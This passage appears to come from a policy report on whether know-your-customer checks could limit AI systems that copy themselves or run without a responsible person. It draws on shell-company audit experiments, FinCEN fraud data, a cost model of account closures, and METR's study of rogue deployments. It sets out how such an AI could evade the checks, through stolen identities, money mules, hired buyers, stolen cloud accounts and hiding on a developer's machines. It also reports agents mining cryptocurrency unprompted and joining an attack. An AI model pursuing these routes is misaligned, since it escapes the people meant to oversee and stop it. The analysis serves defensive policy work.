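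Access to cryptocurrency is weak evidence that a model can acquire it. Any model that can run a few lines of code can make a wallet, so a test for access would flag nearly every capable model and wouldn't help a developer identify the ones to worry about. The agent that spent $39.26 had access to cryptocurrency but acquired none. A more useful test would be whether a model can gain more than it spends, which is Qu and colleagues' break-even condition.

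Marino and Juels have a stronger case if they mean that cryptocurrency makes other abilities more dangerous. The models that failed AISI's KYC check handled cryptocurrency well. A model paid through a bank must both earn money and pass for a real customer, whereas a model with a cryptocurrency wallet only has to earn money. If, for illustration, a model had a 20% chance of earning money and a 5% chance of passing for a customer, and the two were independent, it would succeed 1% of the time with a bank and 20% of the time with a wallet.

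The failed sales agents are also poor evidence about agents that get money in ways other than selling. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on social media, held a joke cryptocurrency whose value rose above $1 million after the chatbot promoted it. That was probably a fluke of a speculative market, but it shows that an AI can end up with a large balance without being good at any job. Theft is more worrying. Some smart contracts hold large sums, and a program that finds a flaw in one can send the money to its own wallet. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent under pressure to earn may discover that illegal work pays better than legal work, even if nobody designed it to break the law.

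Marino and Juels concede that the public ledger weakens their case, and it may weaken it more than they allow. When a bank customer rents 64 servers, the payment records are private to the bank, but anyone can watch a wallet make the same payments on a public blockchain. Someone who knew the address where Conway collected its money could list every wallet that had paid it. An issuer could freeze those wallets without knowing who owned them.

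Marino and Juels propose safeguards that include spending limits, wallets that need a second signature from a human, and human approval for unusual payments. Circle's test suggests that limits work when a developer builds them into the wallet, but those limits don't apply to a wallet that an agent makes for itself. Marino and Juels expect some agents to learn to make their own wallets unprompted. They cite a case that came close, in which researchers at Alibaba found that one of their agents had opened hidden network connections and begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

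## How often do identity checks fail against people who try to beat them?

A check's failure rate is the share of false applicants who get through. Bank and police records show at most how many got through, not how many tried, because criminals don't report their attempts. A group of political scientists got both numbers by posing as customers.

### Asking for a company that nobody can trace

In 2010 and 2011, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed firms that set up companies for a fee, posing as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant asked what a shell company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. A shell company has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. FATF's rules require that such a company can be traced to its beneficial owner, and the firm that forms it is usually best placed to check who that is.

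The researchers sent more than 7,000 emails to nearly 3,800 firms (published counts differ slightly), and about 60% got no answer. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification (a certified copy of a photo ID), and 22% asked for no identification at all.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the two rounds:

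| What happened to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| The firm refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| The firm wanted certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| The firm wanted photo ID, but not certified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| The firm offered a company with no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

(The published shares do not add up to exactly 100%.) More firms refused in the second round, but among those willing to sell, the share that asked for no identification rose from about 30% to about 40%. Between the rounds, FATF revised its standards and many countries tightened their ownership laws. Findley and colleagues are cautious about the apparent decline in checks, because the second round used a wider search for firms and some of the original ones had closed, but it is hard to argue that checks improved.

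They also calculate how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company. Worldwide, the average was about 11 in the first round and 10 in the second. In the first round it was about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres, which are usually blamed for hiding money. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found that OECD firms complied significantly less than the others.

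American firms did not reply to 78% of the emails. Of the 660 replies they sent, 274 (42%) offered a company without identification. The share for the rest of the world was about 16%, calculated by subtracting the American figures from the totals.

Zimmerman reports that compliance was highest where governments regulated and audited the firms, which many countries, including the US, did not do. Cost does not explain these differences, since firms in poorer countries managed to comply. Reminding firms of the international rules had no significant effect, but American firms became more careful when the email falsely claimed that the US tax authority enforced the rules. That fits Kraakman's idea of a gatekeeper, who checks because they will be punished if they don't.

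Written laws were a poor guide to how firms behaved. Findley and colleagues scored the financial-secrecy laws of 61 jurisdictions and compared the scores with firms' behavior in the places that had enough replies. The scores accounted for only about 17% of the variation, though Findley and colleagues call the relationship relatively strong. Sharman (2014), in *Global Shell Games*, reports almost no correspondence between the experiment's results and FATF's ratings of countries.

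The experiment measured offers rather than sales. The researchers wrote again when a reply did not answer the question about documents, but a firm might still have asked for a passport before taking the money, so the result may make the checks look worse than they are. They also counted silence as a success for the rules, which makes the checks look better than they are, because many firms probably just don't answer foreign strangers. The 10% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

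### Whether banks look harder at risky customers

A company is of limited use without a bank account, so the researchers tested banks next. This time they formed real companies, some in places with a high risk of corruption, terrorism or tax evasion and others in low-risk places, and emailed banks around the world to ask for a corporate account. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found that a company's risk made little or no difference to whether banks replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner.

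The published summary gives no rates, but an earlier conference draft does. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports that banks answered 22.7% of 15,563 emails. About three-quarters of the banks had already ignored a harmless test message, so most of the non-replies were probably not due to caution. Banks treated a company with $30 million of business like one with $500,000. The minority that reacted to danger signs, such as a company from a country associated with terrorism, turned the customer away rather than asking for more proof.

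The researchers think large organisations follow scripts, so a clerk with a standard list of documents sends it to everyone, whatever the rules say about judging each customer's risk. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, made a similar point in 2019 when he said that banks' preventive measures had a "100% failure rate" and too often amounted to ticking boxes.

A bank could score badly on this test and still be hard to fool, though, if it demanded every owner's certified passport regardless of risk. The more damaging result is that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's real owner, which the journalists' consortium ICIJ also reported. Those banks would apparently have accepted the passport of whoever was handling the application. The US rules described earlier leave room for a stand-in, and the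 bank experiment suggests that a large minority of banks worldwide leave even more room.

These replies were the first step in opening an account, and a bank could still have asked about the owner later.

### What banks notice and report

FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* counts the identity fraud that US financial firms noticed and reported. About 1.6 million of the 3.8 million suspicious-activity reports they filed in 2021, or 42%, involved somebody exploiting an identity process. Those 1.6 million reports covered $212 billion of suspicious activity.

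The $212 billion total includes attempted payments that never went through and can count the same money more than once as it moves between accounts, so it is not a measure of losses. FinCEN based the breakdown below on a larger set of 2.4 million reports. A report can appear under several headings, so the rows overlap.

| Type of activity | Reports, 2021 | Suspicious amount |
|---|---|---|
| General fraud | 1.2 million | $149 billion |
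| False records, such as forged documents | 423,000 | $45 billion |
| Identity theft | 222,000 | $36 billion |
| Laundering money for someone else | 154,000 | $18 billion |
| Taking over a customer's account | 80,000 | $9 billion |
| An invented person built from real and false details | 3,000 | $182 million |

The last row is the closest match to an AI system making up a customer, and its figure is very small. This may be because inventing a person is hard, since banks compare an applicant's details with government records and credit files. It may also be because invented people are hard to detect. FinCEN observes that victims of identity theft sometimes report the fraud themselves, but when the person is invented, there is no such victim to report it. We can't tell from the reports which explanation is right.

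The reports that banks file with FinCEN do not give a failure rate, because banks can report only the fraud they detect. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank with false papers. The bank spots 600 when they apply and another 100 after opening their accounts, so it files 700 reports and never learns about the other 300. A worse bank that spotted only 200 would file fewer reports and appear to have a smaller problem. In FinCEN's data, some firms caught false records when the customer applied, others found them after opening an account or funding a loan, and some learned of them only when another firm or a victim investigated. FinCEN does not say how many cases fell into each group.

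Reports about stolen credentials and misused access made up 18% of all reports but 32% of the dollars. About half of them concerned identity theft, and a better check at account opening might have stopped some of that. The other half, which included account takeovers and insiders abusing their access, accounted for about two-thirds of the dollars in this category. A better check on new customers would probably have done little to prevent those cases.

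### Forged documents and faces

Most of this evidence predates cheap image generators. FinCEN says reports of suspected deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio made with AI) began to increase in 2023 and kept rising in 2024. According to FinCEN (2024), criminals have opened accounts with identity documents that banks suspect were made with AI, and used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. Its alert gives no count of cases.

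Banks often found these forged documents only when they reviewed a customer's application again. Sometimes the customer's behaviour prompted the review, such as a burst of rapid transactions or many disputed payments on a new account. So a forged document that passes the first check may still be caught later, but by then the account has been in use.

FinCEN recommends live checks, in which the customer responds by video or audio. It concedes that criminals can generate synthetic responses, although these may contain inconsistencies that reveal they are fake.

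The high accuracy figures that companies publish for their detection software mean little without an outside test. In September 2023 the standards agency NIST published a test of 82 programs from 45 developers against nine kinds of fake, such as a photograph or mask held up to a camera. Some programs could catch two or three kinds, but none caught all nine. The test did not cover AI-generated video fed into a live check, and both the fakes and the detectors have changed a lot since. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security was running tests closer to what a bank needs, which measured how well software could detect fake documents, match a selfie to an ID, and tell whether the face belonged to a live person.

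A detector also has to let honest people through. Suppose a bank gets 100,000 applications, 100 of them with a fake face, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of real customers. It would stop 90 impostors and hold up 999 real customers. The bank loses business when real customers give up, while others bear much of the harm from impostors, so it has a reason to set the detector leniently.

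Models failed AISI's simulated KYC check, but AISI expected that result to become outdated as image generators improved. AISI also tested whether a model could pass unaided, while the people in FinCEN's cases could choose the tools, fix mistakes and try another bank.

In the second round of the shell-company experiment, 9.1% of emails led to a request for an uncertified copy of a photo ID, which counted as partial compliance. If software can now produce a convincing copy, those requests stop very little. Another 10% of emails led to an offer with no identification, so about one email in five would have reached a firm with no effective check.

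### How much criminal money the system recovers

The best-known numbers about anti-money-laundering rules measure the share of criminal income that governments take back, not how often identity checks fail. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office, UNODC, estimated that authorities worldwide seize or freeze less than 1% of the money that criminals launder through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014, and eventually confiscated 1.1%.

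In a 2020 article, the policy researcher Ronald Pol wrote that anti-money-laundering rules were possibly the world's least effective policy experiment. He calculated that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

Recovery rates do not measure deterrence, because they count only money from crimes that went ahead. Suppose criminals would earn $100 billion without identity checks but earn only $50 billion with them, because the checks make many schemes impractical. The police might recover 1% in both cases, even though the checks have prevented $50 billion in criminal earnings. Recovery rates also rely on guesses about total criminal earnings, since nobody has accounts for organised crime.

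Pol's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Governments impose large costs on banks and their customers, and the deterrent effect that would justify those costs is mostly an assumption. The shell-company experiment doesn't support that assumption either. If a customer can get an untraceable company by writing to ten firms, the checks on company formation can't deter many determined people, though they may put off lazy or frightened ones.

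Recovery is slow even when the victim is known. FinCEN's programme to intercept stolen money has recovered just over $1 billion for 5,790 US victims since 2015, according to TechRadar's *US Treasury wants banks to be better at filing cyber scam reports*. Firms' reports of suspected crypto investment scams alone add up to about $12.7 billion between September 2023 and the end of 2025. These figures can't be used to calculate a recovery rate, because they cover different periods and crimes and the second includes double counting. TechRadar explains the gap by noting that each firm usually sees only one step of a scam. A bank may see a transfer to an exchange, while the exchange sees a customer buying tokens and sending them away.

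Recovery rates matter less for an AI system than for a drug dealer. A dealer who keeps 99% of his income can buy a house with it, and the police have years to find the house. An AI system trying to run more copies of itself spends its money on servers as soon as it earns it, so there would be little left to confiscate. It matters more whether the system can open an account and how long the account stays open.

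### What carries over to an AI system

Trying repeatedly is the method that carries over best to AI systems. The first experiment was, in effect, a small team sending thousands of similar emails, and a language model could send as many for very little money. At the second round's rate of 10%, an applicant who wrote to 30 firms would have a 96% chance of at least one offer with no identification, if the replies were independent. They probably aren't, because some firms never ask for identification and others always do. But that hardly helps the defenders, because a customer needs only one offer and many firms made them. The 616 offers without identification in the first round must have come from at least 200 different firms, since no firm got more than three rounds of emails.

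A shell company still costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. The AI system in the earlier example, which has a surplus of 50 cents an hour, would need about 83 days to save $1,000. The company would not come with a bank account.

Other parts of the evidence on human fraudsters are a poor guide to AI systems, because a human has a face and can turn up in person. When the researchers phoned a sample of banks that had ignored their emails, a few said that they did not open accounts for foreigners or that they required in-person verification. Getting a certified passport copy also requires someone to take the passport to an official or a lawyer. Generated images do not help with either requirement, though only 5.6% of the emails in the second round led to a request for certified ID.

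An invented person also normally has no credit file for a bank to check. Thieves get around that by using a real person's identity, which is perhaps why FinCEN's reports on identity theft outnumber those on invented people by more than 70 to one. A model with access to stolen data could do the same, but the person whose identity it used might notice and complain.

Much of the evasion in FinCEN's reports needs accomplices. The 154,000 reports of laundering for someone else involve people who let others use their names or accounts, including "money mules", who move money for criminals. Criminals often recruit mules online, and some mules don't know that they are part of a crime. An AI system might recruit people in the same way. A human would then be on file, but might not know that a program was behind the account.

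Fear of prison also keeps an unknown number of human criminals from trying. Evidence from people who did try leaves out those who were deterred, so it probably understates how well the checks work against people and overstates how well they would work against software. On the other hand, many fraudsters are experienced and can see what happens to one forged application before making the next, practice that AISI's models did not have.

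Monitoring after an account opens is harder to judge. FinCEN's warning signs for a fake customer include disputed payments, money that leaves as soon as it arrives, and transfers to gambling sites. These are signs of fraud, so an AI system that sold a real service and paid for servers would show few of them, and its account might last longer than a criminal's. But FinCEN also lists apparently coordinated activity among many similar accounts, and 64 copies of the system that each opened an account and spent the money on the same kind of server would fit that description well.

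## How far would the checks hold back an AI acting without a responsible person?

Identity checks would probably do more to limit the size of an AI system acting without a responsible person than to stop it from running at all. Large customers attract more scrutiny than small ones, so such a system would find it much harder to get thousands of chips than a single server. It might also get computing power without buying it, in which case checks on buyers would not affect it.

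### The 2024 exchange

People argued over this in the replies to *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, which Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published on 31 May 2024. One critic thought Segerie had exaggerated the danger, because an AI system that copied itself would live on the fringes of society, always hiding from people who wanted to shut it down. The critic added that, to stay relevant, the system would have to improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies improved their models, with far fewer computers. The critic accepted that such a system might make money through crime, which is hard to stop, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop it from paying for compute.

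Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disagreed. In *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that shutting down every rogue AI operation might be "quite tough", although limiting their size was certainly possible. An AI with money would still have to get GPUs, set up any it owned rather than rented, and evade the people looking for it. He did not expect getting GPUs to be much of an obstacle, because he could buy or rent them himself in many places with hardly any KYC.

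Another participant agreed with him, saying that cutting off the supply would require controlling who rents servers with eight H100s, which looked difficult. Someone else reported having rented three such servers the week before without any KYC. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 100 companies that rent out GPUs, so a customer whom one company turns away can try many others.

The story about the three servers does not show that someone can rent a server without any identity check, because the participant did not say how he paid. If he used a credit card, the card's issuer had already identified him. To avoid every check, he would have needed a seller that takes stablecoins from strangers, as Conway says it does.

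Wijk and the critic disagreed less than it first appears. Wijk said he was not claiming that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company, and he expected GPUs to become harder for them to get over time. The critic was mostly discussing AI systems that spend millions of dollars on compute, because the police have many ways to find an operation that large. So both thought that people could keep rogue AIs small, though Wijk doubted that anyone could get rid of the small ones.

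Segerie also thought that KYC for cloud providers might not be a sufficient defence. He expected an AI to be really hard to remove if it could hide on laptops and get help from a few people.

How much that matters depends on what a small, persistent population of AI systems could do. The critic considered such a population a minor problem compared with the benefits of AI and the danger from the millions of AI systems that companies would deploy on purpose. Another participant worried about a future in which governments want to slow AI development, and roughly guessed that rogue AIs that kept improving in the meantime might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. The critic replied that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict rogue AIs as well. That seems too optimistic, since a government can send inspectors to a handful of AI companies with known addresses but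 might not know where a hidden program is running.

### What it might cost to keep accounts open

Nobody has measured what identity checks would cost an ownerless AI. The following model is only an illustration, and its inputs are invented.

Suppose the AI needs n bank, payment and cloud accounts in total at any time. Each month, the provider closes each account with probability q, and the AI pays c to replace it. Replacing closed accounts costs the AI an average of n × q × c a month.

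If an AI has ten accounts, each with a 30% chance of being closed in a given month, and a replacement costs $500, it loses three accounts a month on average and pays $1,500 to replace them. A server with eight GPUs, at $2.50 an hour each, costs $14,600 a month, so the checks add about a tenth to the bill. If firms close 90% of accounts each month and a replacement costs $5,000, the AI pays $45,000 a month, about three times the cost of the server.

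An eight-GPU server is a realistic unit of compute. *Show HN*, an April 2026 announcement of a service for sharing GPUs, put the cost of running DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, on eight H100 GPUs at about $14,000 a month.

H100 rental prices have varied widely. They were above $4.70 an hour for most of 2023 and about $2.85 at the start of 2024, according to the newsletter Latent Space. At the end of April 2026, MiningBoard's *Rent Nvidia H100* listed two providers, one at $3.20 and the other at $4.71. A month later, the rental site Clore.ai advertised H100s for $1.89 in its own price table, *Rent H100*.

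| Price of an H100 per hour | Eight-GPU server per month | Weak checks ($1,500) as a share | Strict checks ($45,000) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.89 (Clore.ai, May 2026) | $11,000 | 14% | 4.1 times |
| $2.50 (the example) | $14,600 | 10% | 3.1 times |
| $3.96 (MiningBoard average, April 2026) | $23,100 | 6% | 1.9 times |
| $4.70 (most of 2023) | $27,400 | 5% | 1.6 times |

The price of a GPU matters much less than the strictness of the checks. Going from the lowest price in the table to the highest multiplies the server bill by about 2.5, while going from weak checks to strict ones multiplies the cost of identity by 30. At every GPU price in the table, weak checks add little to the server bill, and strict checks cost more than the server.

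### What makes a check bind

Identity costs are better compared with an AI's profit than with its rent, because a check stops the AI when paying for it uses up that profit. Suppose the system on the $14,600 server earns 10% more than its rent, or $16,060 a month. It has $1,460 left after rent and the weak checks cost $1,500 a month, so it slowly goes broke. A system that earns 50% more than its rent has $7,300 left, or $5,800 after paying for identity, so it would grow about a fifth more slowly. Under the strict checks, a system would have to earn four times its rent to survive.

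In another argument from the 2024 thread, one participant expected that companies would run AI services that rent their own servers and start their own copies before ownerless AIs could, with a human keeping the power to switch the services off. Competition between these companies would push the price of AI services down towards the cost of compute, so an ownerless AI would earn only about enough to pay for its own compute. It would also have to keep replacing its accounts and could not pass that cost on to customers, whereas a company passes its identity checks once and keeps its accounts for years.

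If that is right, even weak checks could keep ownerless AIs out of honest business. The argument doesn't apply to crime, since a program that steals money does not have to undercut anybody. The critic in the thread thought that crime would be the hard part to stop.

The replacement cost c also includes the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt to open an account costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, the AI spends an average of $500 for each account it gets. To raise that to $5,000, firms would have to make each attempt ten times as expensive or let through only one in a hundred. The experiments with shell companies suggest that many firms are far less strict than that, although nobody has published the equivalent rate for bank accounts opened by software.

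Freezing money also raises c. If the AI spreads its server bill evenly over ten accounts, each one handles $1,460 a month. If a firm closes an account and freezes a month's share, the AI loses $1,960 instead of $500. The weak checks would then cost the AI $5,880 a month, or 40% of the server bill, even if firms got no better at identifying customers. The loss would be smaller if the money passed through the accounts quickly. Freezing may be the most useful step a bank can take when the customer doesn't exist.

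Checks could also stop an AI by closing all its accounts at once, a risk the monthly average doesn't show. With ten independent accounts, this would happen in about one month in 170,000 at a 30% closure rate, and about one month in three at a 90% rate. But the accounts probably would not be independent, because one program would be using them all in similar ways, and a bank or cloud provider that recognised the pattern could close every account it held for the AI. An AI that lost all its accounts would run until its next server bill, unless it had tokens in a self-custody wallet and a seller willing to take them.

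Strict checks at sign-up are not enough if firms rarely close accounts afterwards. If each account took $5,000 worth of effort to open but firms closed only 1% of accounts a month, an AI that had already opened ten would spend about $500 a month replacing closed ones. Frequent closure is not enough either if replacements are cheap. If each account cost $50 to open and firms closed 90% a month, maintaining ten would cost only about $450 a month. The checks hold an AI back only if accounts are both expensive to open and difficult to keep, and different departments or companies usually handle sign-up and closure.

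### Would anyone close the accounts?

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a policy paper on renting chips that the US restricts, points out that cloud providers have the technical means to act. It is less clear that they would use them. *How do you shut down an escaped model?*, a forum question prompted by the 2024 exchange, asks what would happen if someone telephoned Amazon's cloud business to report a rogue AI on its servers. It asks whether the staff would take the call seriously, and whether they would have a legal right to shut the AI down, especially if the account holder was cooperating with it. The legal right is probably the smaller problem, because cloud contracts normally let a provider suspend an account that threatens security or breaks its rules. But an AI that paid its bills and harmed nobody might break no rule, and a provider would lose a customer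 by closing its account.

One participant in the 2024 thread put the chance that humanity would hunt down and shut off all autonomous AIs at only about 60%. He thought there might be no major effort to limit them if they behaved like small companies and didn't interfere with others. In the model, q would then be the rate at which banks and cloud providers already close accounts for fraud or unpaid bills, and an honest, solvent AI would lose accounts less often than that.

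A single campaign of closures would not be enough either, because the closure rate has to stay high month after month. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post about small AI agents that copy themselves, gives the example of Emotet, a family of malicious software. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. Police could at least arrest Emotet's operators, which they could not do with an AI acting without a responsible person.

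### Small agents, single servers and thousands of chips

The agents in *Personality Self-Replicators* run on software like OpenClaw, an open-source program that sends requests to a hosted model. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one such agent from another. The weights of a large model take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much. In the post's example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to rent a small server, downloads the software, copies its files across and starts the new agent. Nothing goes wrong because Alice asked for the copy, but the post is about what happens when the agent does this unasked, or when Alice stops paying attention.

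A small agent faces few identity checks. Some hosting services are free, and its owner may have given it a credit card or left a browser logged in to a payment account. But a serious check would raise its costs proportionally more than a larger system's. The sales agent that earned nothing in 14 days cost about $2.80 a day to run, or $85 a month. If it needed an account that had a 30% chance of being closed each month and cost $500 to replace, that would add $150 a month, nearly tripling its costs. The same check adds only 1% to the bill for an eight-GPU server. Relative to cost, checks are most effective against the customers that firms and governments exempt because checking them isn't worth the money.

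At this size, the company that hosts the model has more power than the bank. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that AI companies learn to recognise requests from such agents and that hosting services look for servers that call AI models unusually often. It suggests that financial firms consider detecting agents and asking more questions when they find one. The post concedes that an agent can switch to another company's model, and it expects more models, including open-weight ones, to become capable enough. It rates the danger as closer to that of computer viruses than to that of a model that has copied its own weights.

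An AI that runs its own weights needs at least one real server, and the largest models need several. In the 2024 thread, one participant guessed that a leading model might need eight to twelve servers of eight H100s each. Wijk considered a larger case, a model of about ten terabytes spread over 20 such servers. The servers would have to pass partial results to each other for every word or part of a word the model produced. He estimated that over an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte a second, the chips would be busy only 20 to 25% of the time. He thought this would probably work, "but not obviously".

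Which identity checks the AI would face depends on how the servers must be connected. If the model needed a cluster with special high-speed links, the AI would face the vetting that comes with leasing one. If ordinary connections were good enough, the AI could rent the 20 servers separately from self-service sites.

Twenty servers, the scale at which the critic expected the police to notice, would cost $292,000 a month at $2.50 per GPU-hour, or about $3.5 million a year. If ten accounts were still enough, the weak checks would add only 0.5% to the bill and the strict ones 15%. Ten probably wouldn't be enough, because clouds limit how many GPUs new customers can rent, so a larger system would need more accounts or a long payment history. These limits make identity costs grow with the system. Without them, the checks would matter less as it grew.

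Government rules add little here. Those 20 servers come to about 2.5 million TPP, a fifth of the 12 million that triggers the November export rule, and that rule applies only to companies from restricted countries. The scheme in Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* would not necessarily cover them either, because it explicitly excludes computing used to run models, though the paper mentions that governments might want to oversee that later.

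The situation is different with thousands of chips. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how INF Tech, a Chinese company, came to use 2,304 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks of them for about $100 million from Aivres, a US-based supplier. Indosat bought them only after it had a customer, and according to sources quoted by the *Wall Street Journal*, Aivres found INF Tech for it. At Clore.ai's price of $3.40 an hour for a similar chip, renting 2,304 would cost about $5.7 million a month.

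The deal between Indosat and INF Tech would have been hard for an anonymous customer even without a special identity check, because Indosat was spending $100 million and wanted to know who would pay it back. An AI in INF Tech's place would have needed a company with a history, people to negotiate for it, and enough credit to persuade a supplier to order hardware. The deal does not show that the checks would stop a well-disguised company, and they did not stop INF Tech, a Chinese company, from using chips it could not have imported. But because of the checks, reporters could find the names of the buyer, the supplier and the customer.

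| What the AI needs | Rough monthly cost | What the checks would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model and a small server | Under $100 | Very little, because firms rarely check customers this small |
| One eight-GPU server | $11,000 to $27,000 | Add a surcharge that a thin profit could not cover |
| About 20 such servers | About $300,000 | Slow it down and create many chances to notice it |
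| More than 2,000 chips | About $5 million | Stop it, unless a credible company acts for it |

The table's bottom row is the strongest case for relying on identity checks, and it depends on the AI having no human help.

### Computing power that the AI doesn't buy

A person who has passed every check may pay an AI agent's bills, in which case the bank's records would be accurate. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists persuasion, money and misguided ideology as reasons why people might help an agent survive, and the creator of Conway's Automaton wanted such agents to exist. In the model, q would drop close to the rate for ordinary customers, because a real person could answer the bank's questions, and c would hardly matter.

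A person who helps an AI would be limited more by money than by identity checks. Few people could spend $14,600 a month to keep one server running, but many could afford $85 for a small agent. A helper could afford more if the AI reimbursed them from its earnings, but the payments might then no longer match what the bank expects from the helper's account.

An AI might also hire somebody to buy for it. Wijk thought that AI agents could recruit people to buy GPUs in shops or to start companies that acquire them, and that in many parts of the world, firms that house other people's servers would not ask too many questions. The AI would then not have to pass identity checks itself, but it would have to trust the intermediary, who could keep the money, go to the police or demand more money after learning who the employer was. An AI with no body and no associates would find it harder than a human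 criminal to threaten a dishonest helper. The intermediary would also risk prosecution.

A hired buyer can get only so much from shops, which don't sell in data-centre quantities. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the best-known gaming card of 2024 had 24, so matching the memory of one eight-GPU H100 server takes about 27 gaming cards. A few people could buy that many with a lot of effort, and no one would have to check who they were.

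An AI that uses stolen access avoids the checks on buyers completely. If it breaks into a company's cloud account, the provider has already verified that company, and the victim pays. One participant in the 2024 thread speculated that an AI good at hacking might control more than 90% of the internet and have more compute than the AI companies. That share looks far too high for useful compute, because most machines on the internet can't run a large model. But a much smaller share would still be more than any AI could rent with the weak accounts in the model. The critic fairly pointed out that this needs expert or superhuman hacking, while buying compute needs only skills that most people have. An AI that can steal compute on a large scale is therefore more dangerous in other ways, and identity checks would be a small part of any defence against it.

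Stolen accounts tend not to last, because the victim sees the bill. But if stealing accounts cost little, a high closure rate would not hinder the AI much, because it could keep replacing them, as it could with $50 accounts.

The AI may also start out with more computing power than it could ever buy. Ryan Greenblatt made this point in reply to Wijk, who had suggested that tests showing an AI could not evade a shutdown would be strong evidence that it was not dangerous. Greenblatt said an AI company might give the model great resources and freedom internally, with few controls. Wijk agreed that he had put it too broadly and said he had meant only AIs operating independently of their developers.

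Two years later, Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led a METR study of this possibility, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In a summary of the report, the podcaster Robert Wiblin gives acquiring more compute as an example of what such agents might want.

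METR acknowledges that its study has limits. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without explanation, and METR let them remove private information from the published version. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. The study is still the best available evidence about this route, and it concerns agents that no bank or cloud provider would have had a reason to check. In July 2026, according to Wijk, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running on computers supplied for a test.

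An AI agent has no rent to pay and no accounts to lose while it stays hidden on its developer's machines. It would first face an identity check if it moved to computers it had to pay for, and by then it could have used its developer's resources to earn money or prepare accounts. How large it could grow before leaving depends on how closely the developer monitors its own computers.

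## Could a law against AI replication rely on identity checks?

A law could use identity checks to help enforce a ban on AI replication, but it would have to define the forbidden copying some other way. The checks establish whether a human or company is responsible for an AI agent. That does not show whether the agent replicates, because an agent with a responsible owner may copy itself thousands of times and one without an owner may never do so.

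### Four duties a law could impose

A law aimed at replication could add to today's checks on bank and cloud customers in four ways.

A law could require cloud and payment firms to record a responsible person for every AI agent that uses their services. A provider often can't tell whether a person or a program is operating a rented server, so it would have to ask, and the law would have to punish customers who lied. The spending threshold for this requirement would need to be low. A threshold of $1,000 a month would exempt an AI that paid for each of its $720-a-month copies through a separate account. A threshold of $500 would cover that AI and exempt most small websites.

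A ban on serving ownerless agents would go further, because a seller with no name to record would have to refuse the sale. Such a ban can't sensibly exempt small sellers, since even the smallest could keep an agent running. It would instead need a test for when a seller counts as knowing that a customer is an ownerless agent. One model is the November export rule, which presumes that a chip seller knows of a forbidden use if the data centre won't answer questions.

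A law could also require firms to report agents that seem to have no owner. US banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. A threshold of that size would cover an eight-GPU server, which costs at least $11,000 a month, but not a small agent that costs $85 a month. Model hosts and clouds are better placed than banks to notice ownerless agents, because banks see only payments. US law shields banks from lawsuits over their reports, and clouds would want the same protection before they reported a paying customer.

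Finally, a law could make people register agents before using them.

| Duty | Who would carry it | Threshold it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Record a responsible person for each agent | Clouds, model hosts, card issuers, exchanges | Spending of about $500 a month |
| Refuse ownerless agents | Every seller of computing power, model access or payment services | No minimum size; liability depends on what the seller knew or should have asked |
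| Report suspected ownerless agents | Mainly clouds and model hosts | Reasonable suspicion, with a minimum sum well below the $5,000 that banks use |
| Register agents | The human or company that deploys the agent, and the firms that deal with it | A kind of act, such as spending money or signing contracts |

### A registered company for every agent

Arbel and colleagues have worked out compulsory registration in the most detail. They would create a new kind of legal person, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It would work as follows:

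1. A human sets up the company and discloses that they own it. Many US states let the owners of an LLC stay off the public record, but an A-corp's owners could not, and a change of owner would take effect only after public recording, as with a house.
2. The company gets an identification number. It can own property, make contracts, sue and face lawsuits.
3. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager. Whoever holds the key can spend the company's money and sign its contracts.
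4. The manager issues tokens with narrower powers to other AI systems. One system might be able to look at a home network's settings without changing them, and another might be able to spend up to $100.
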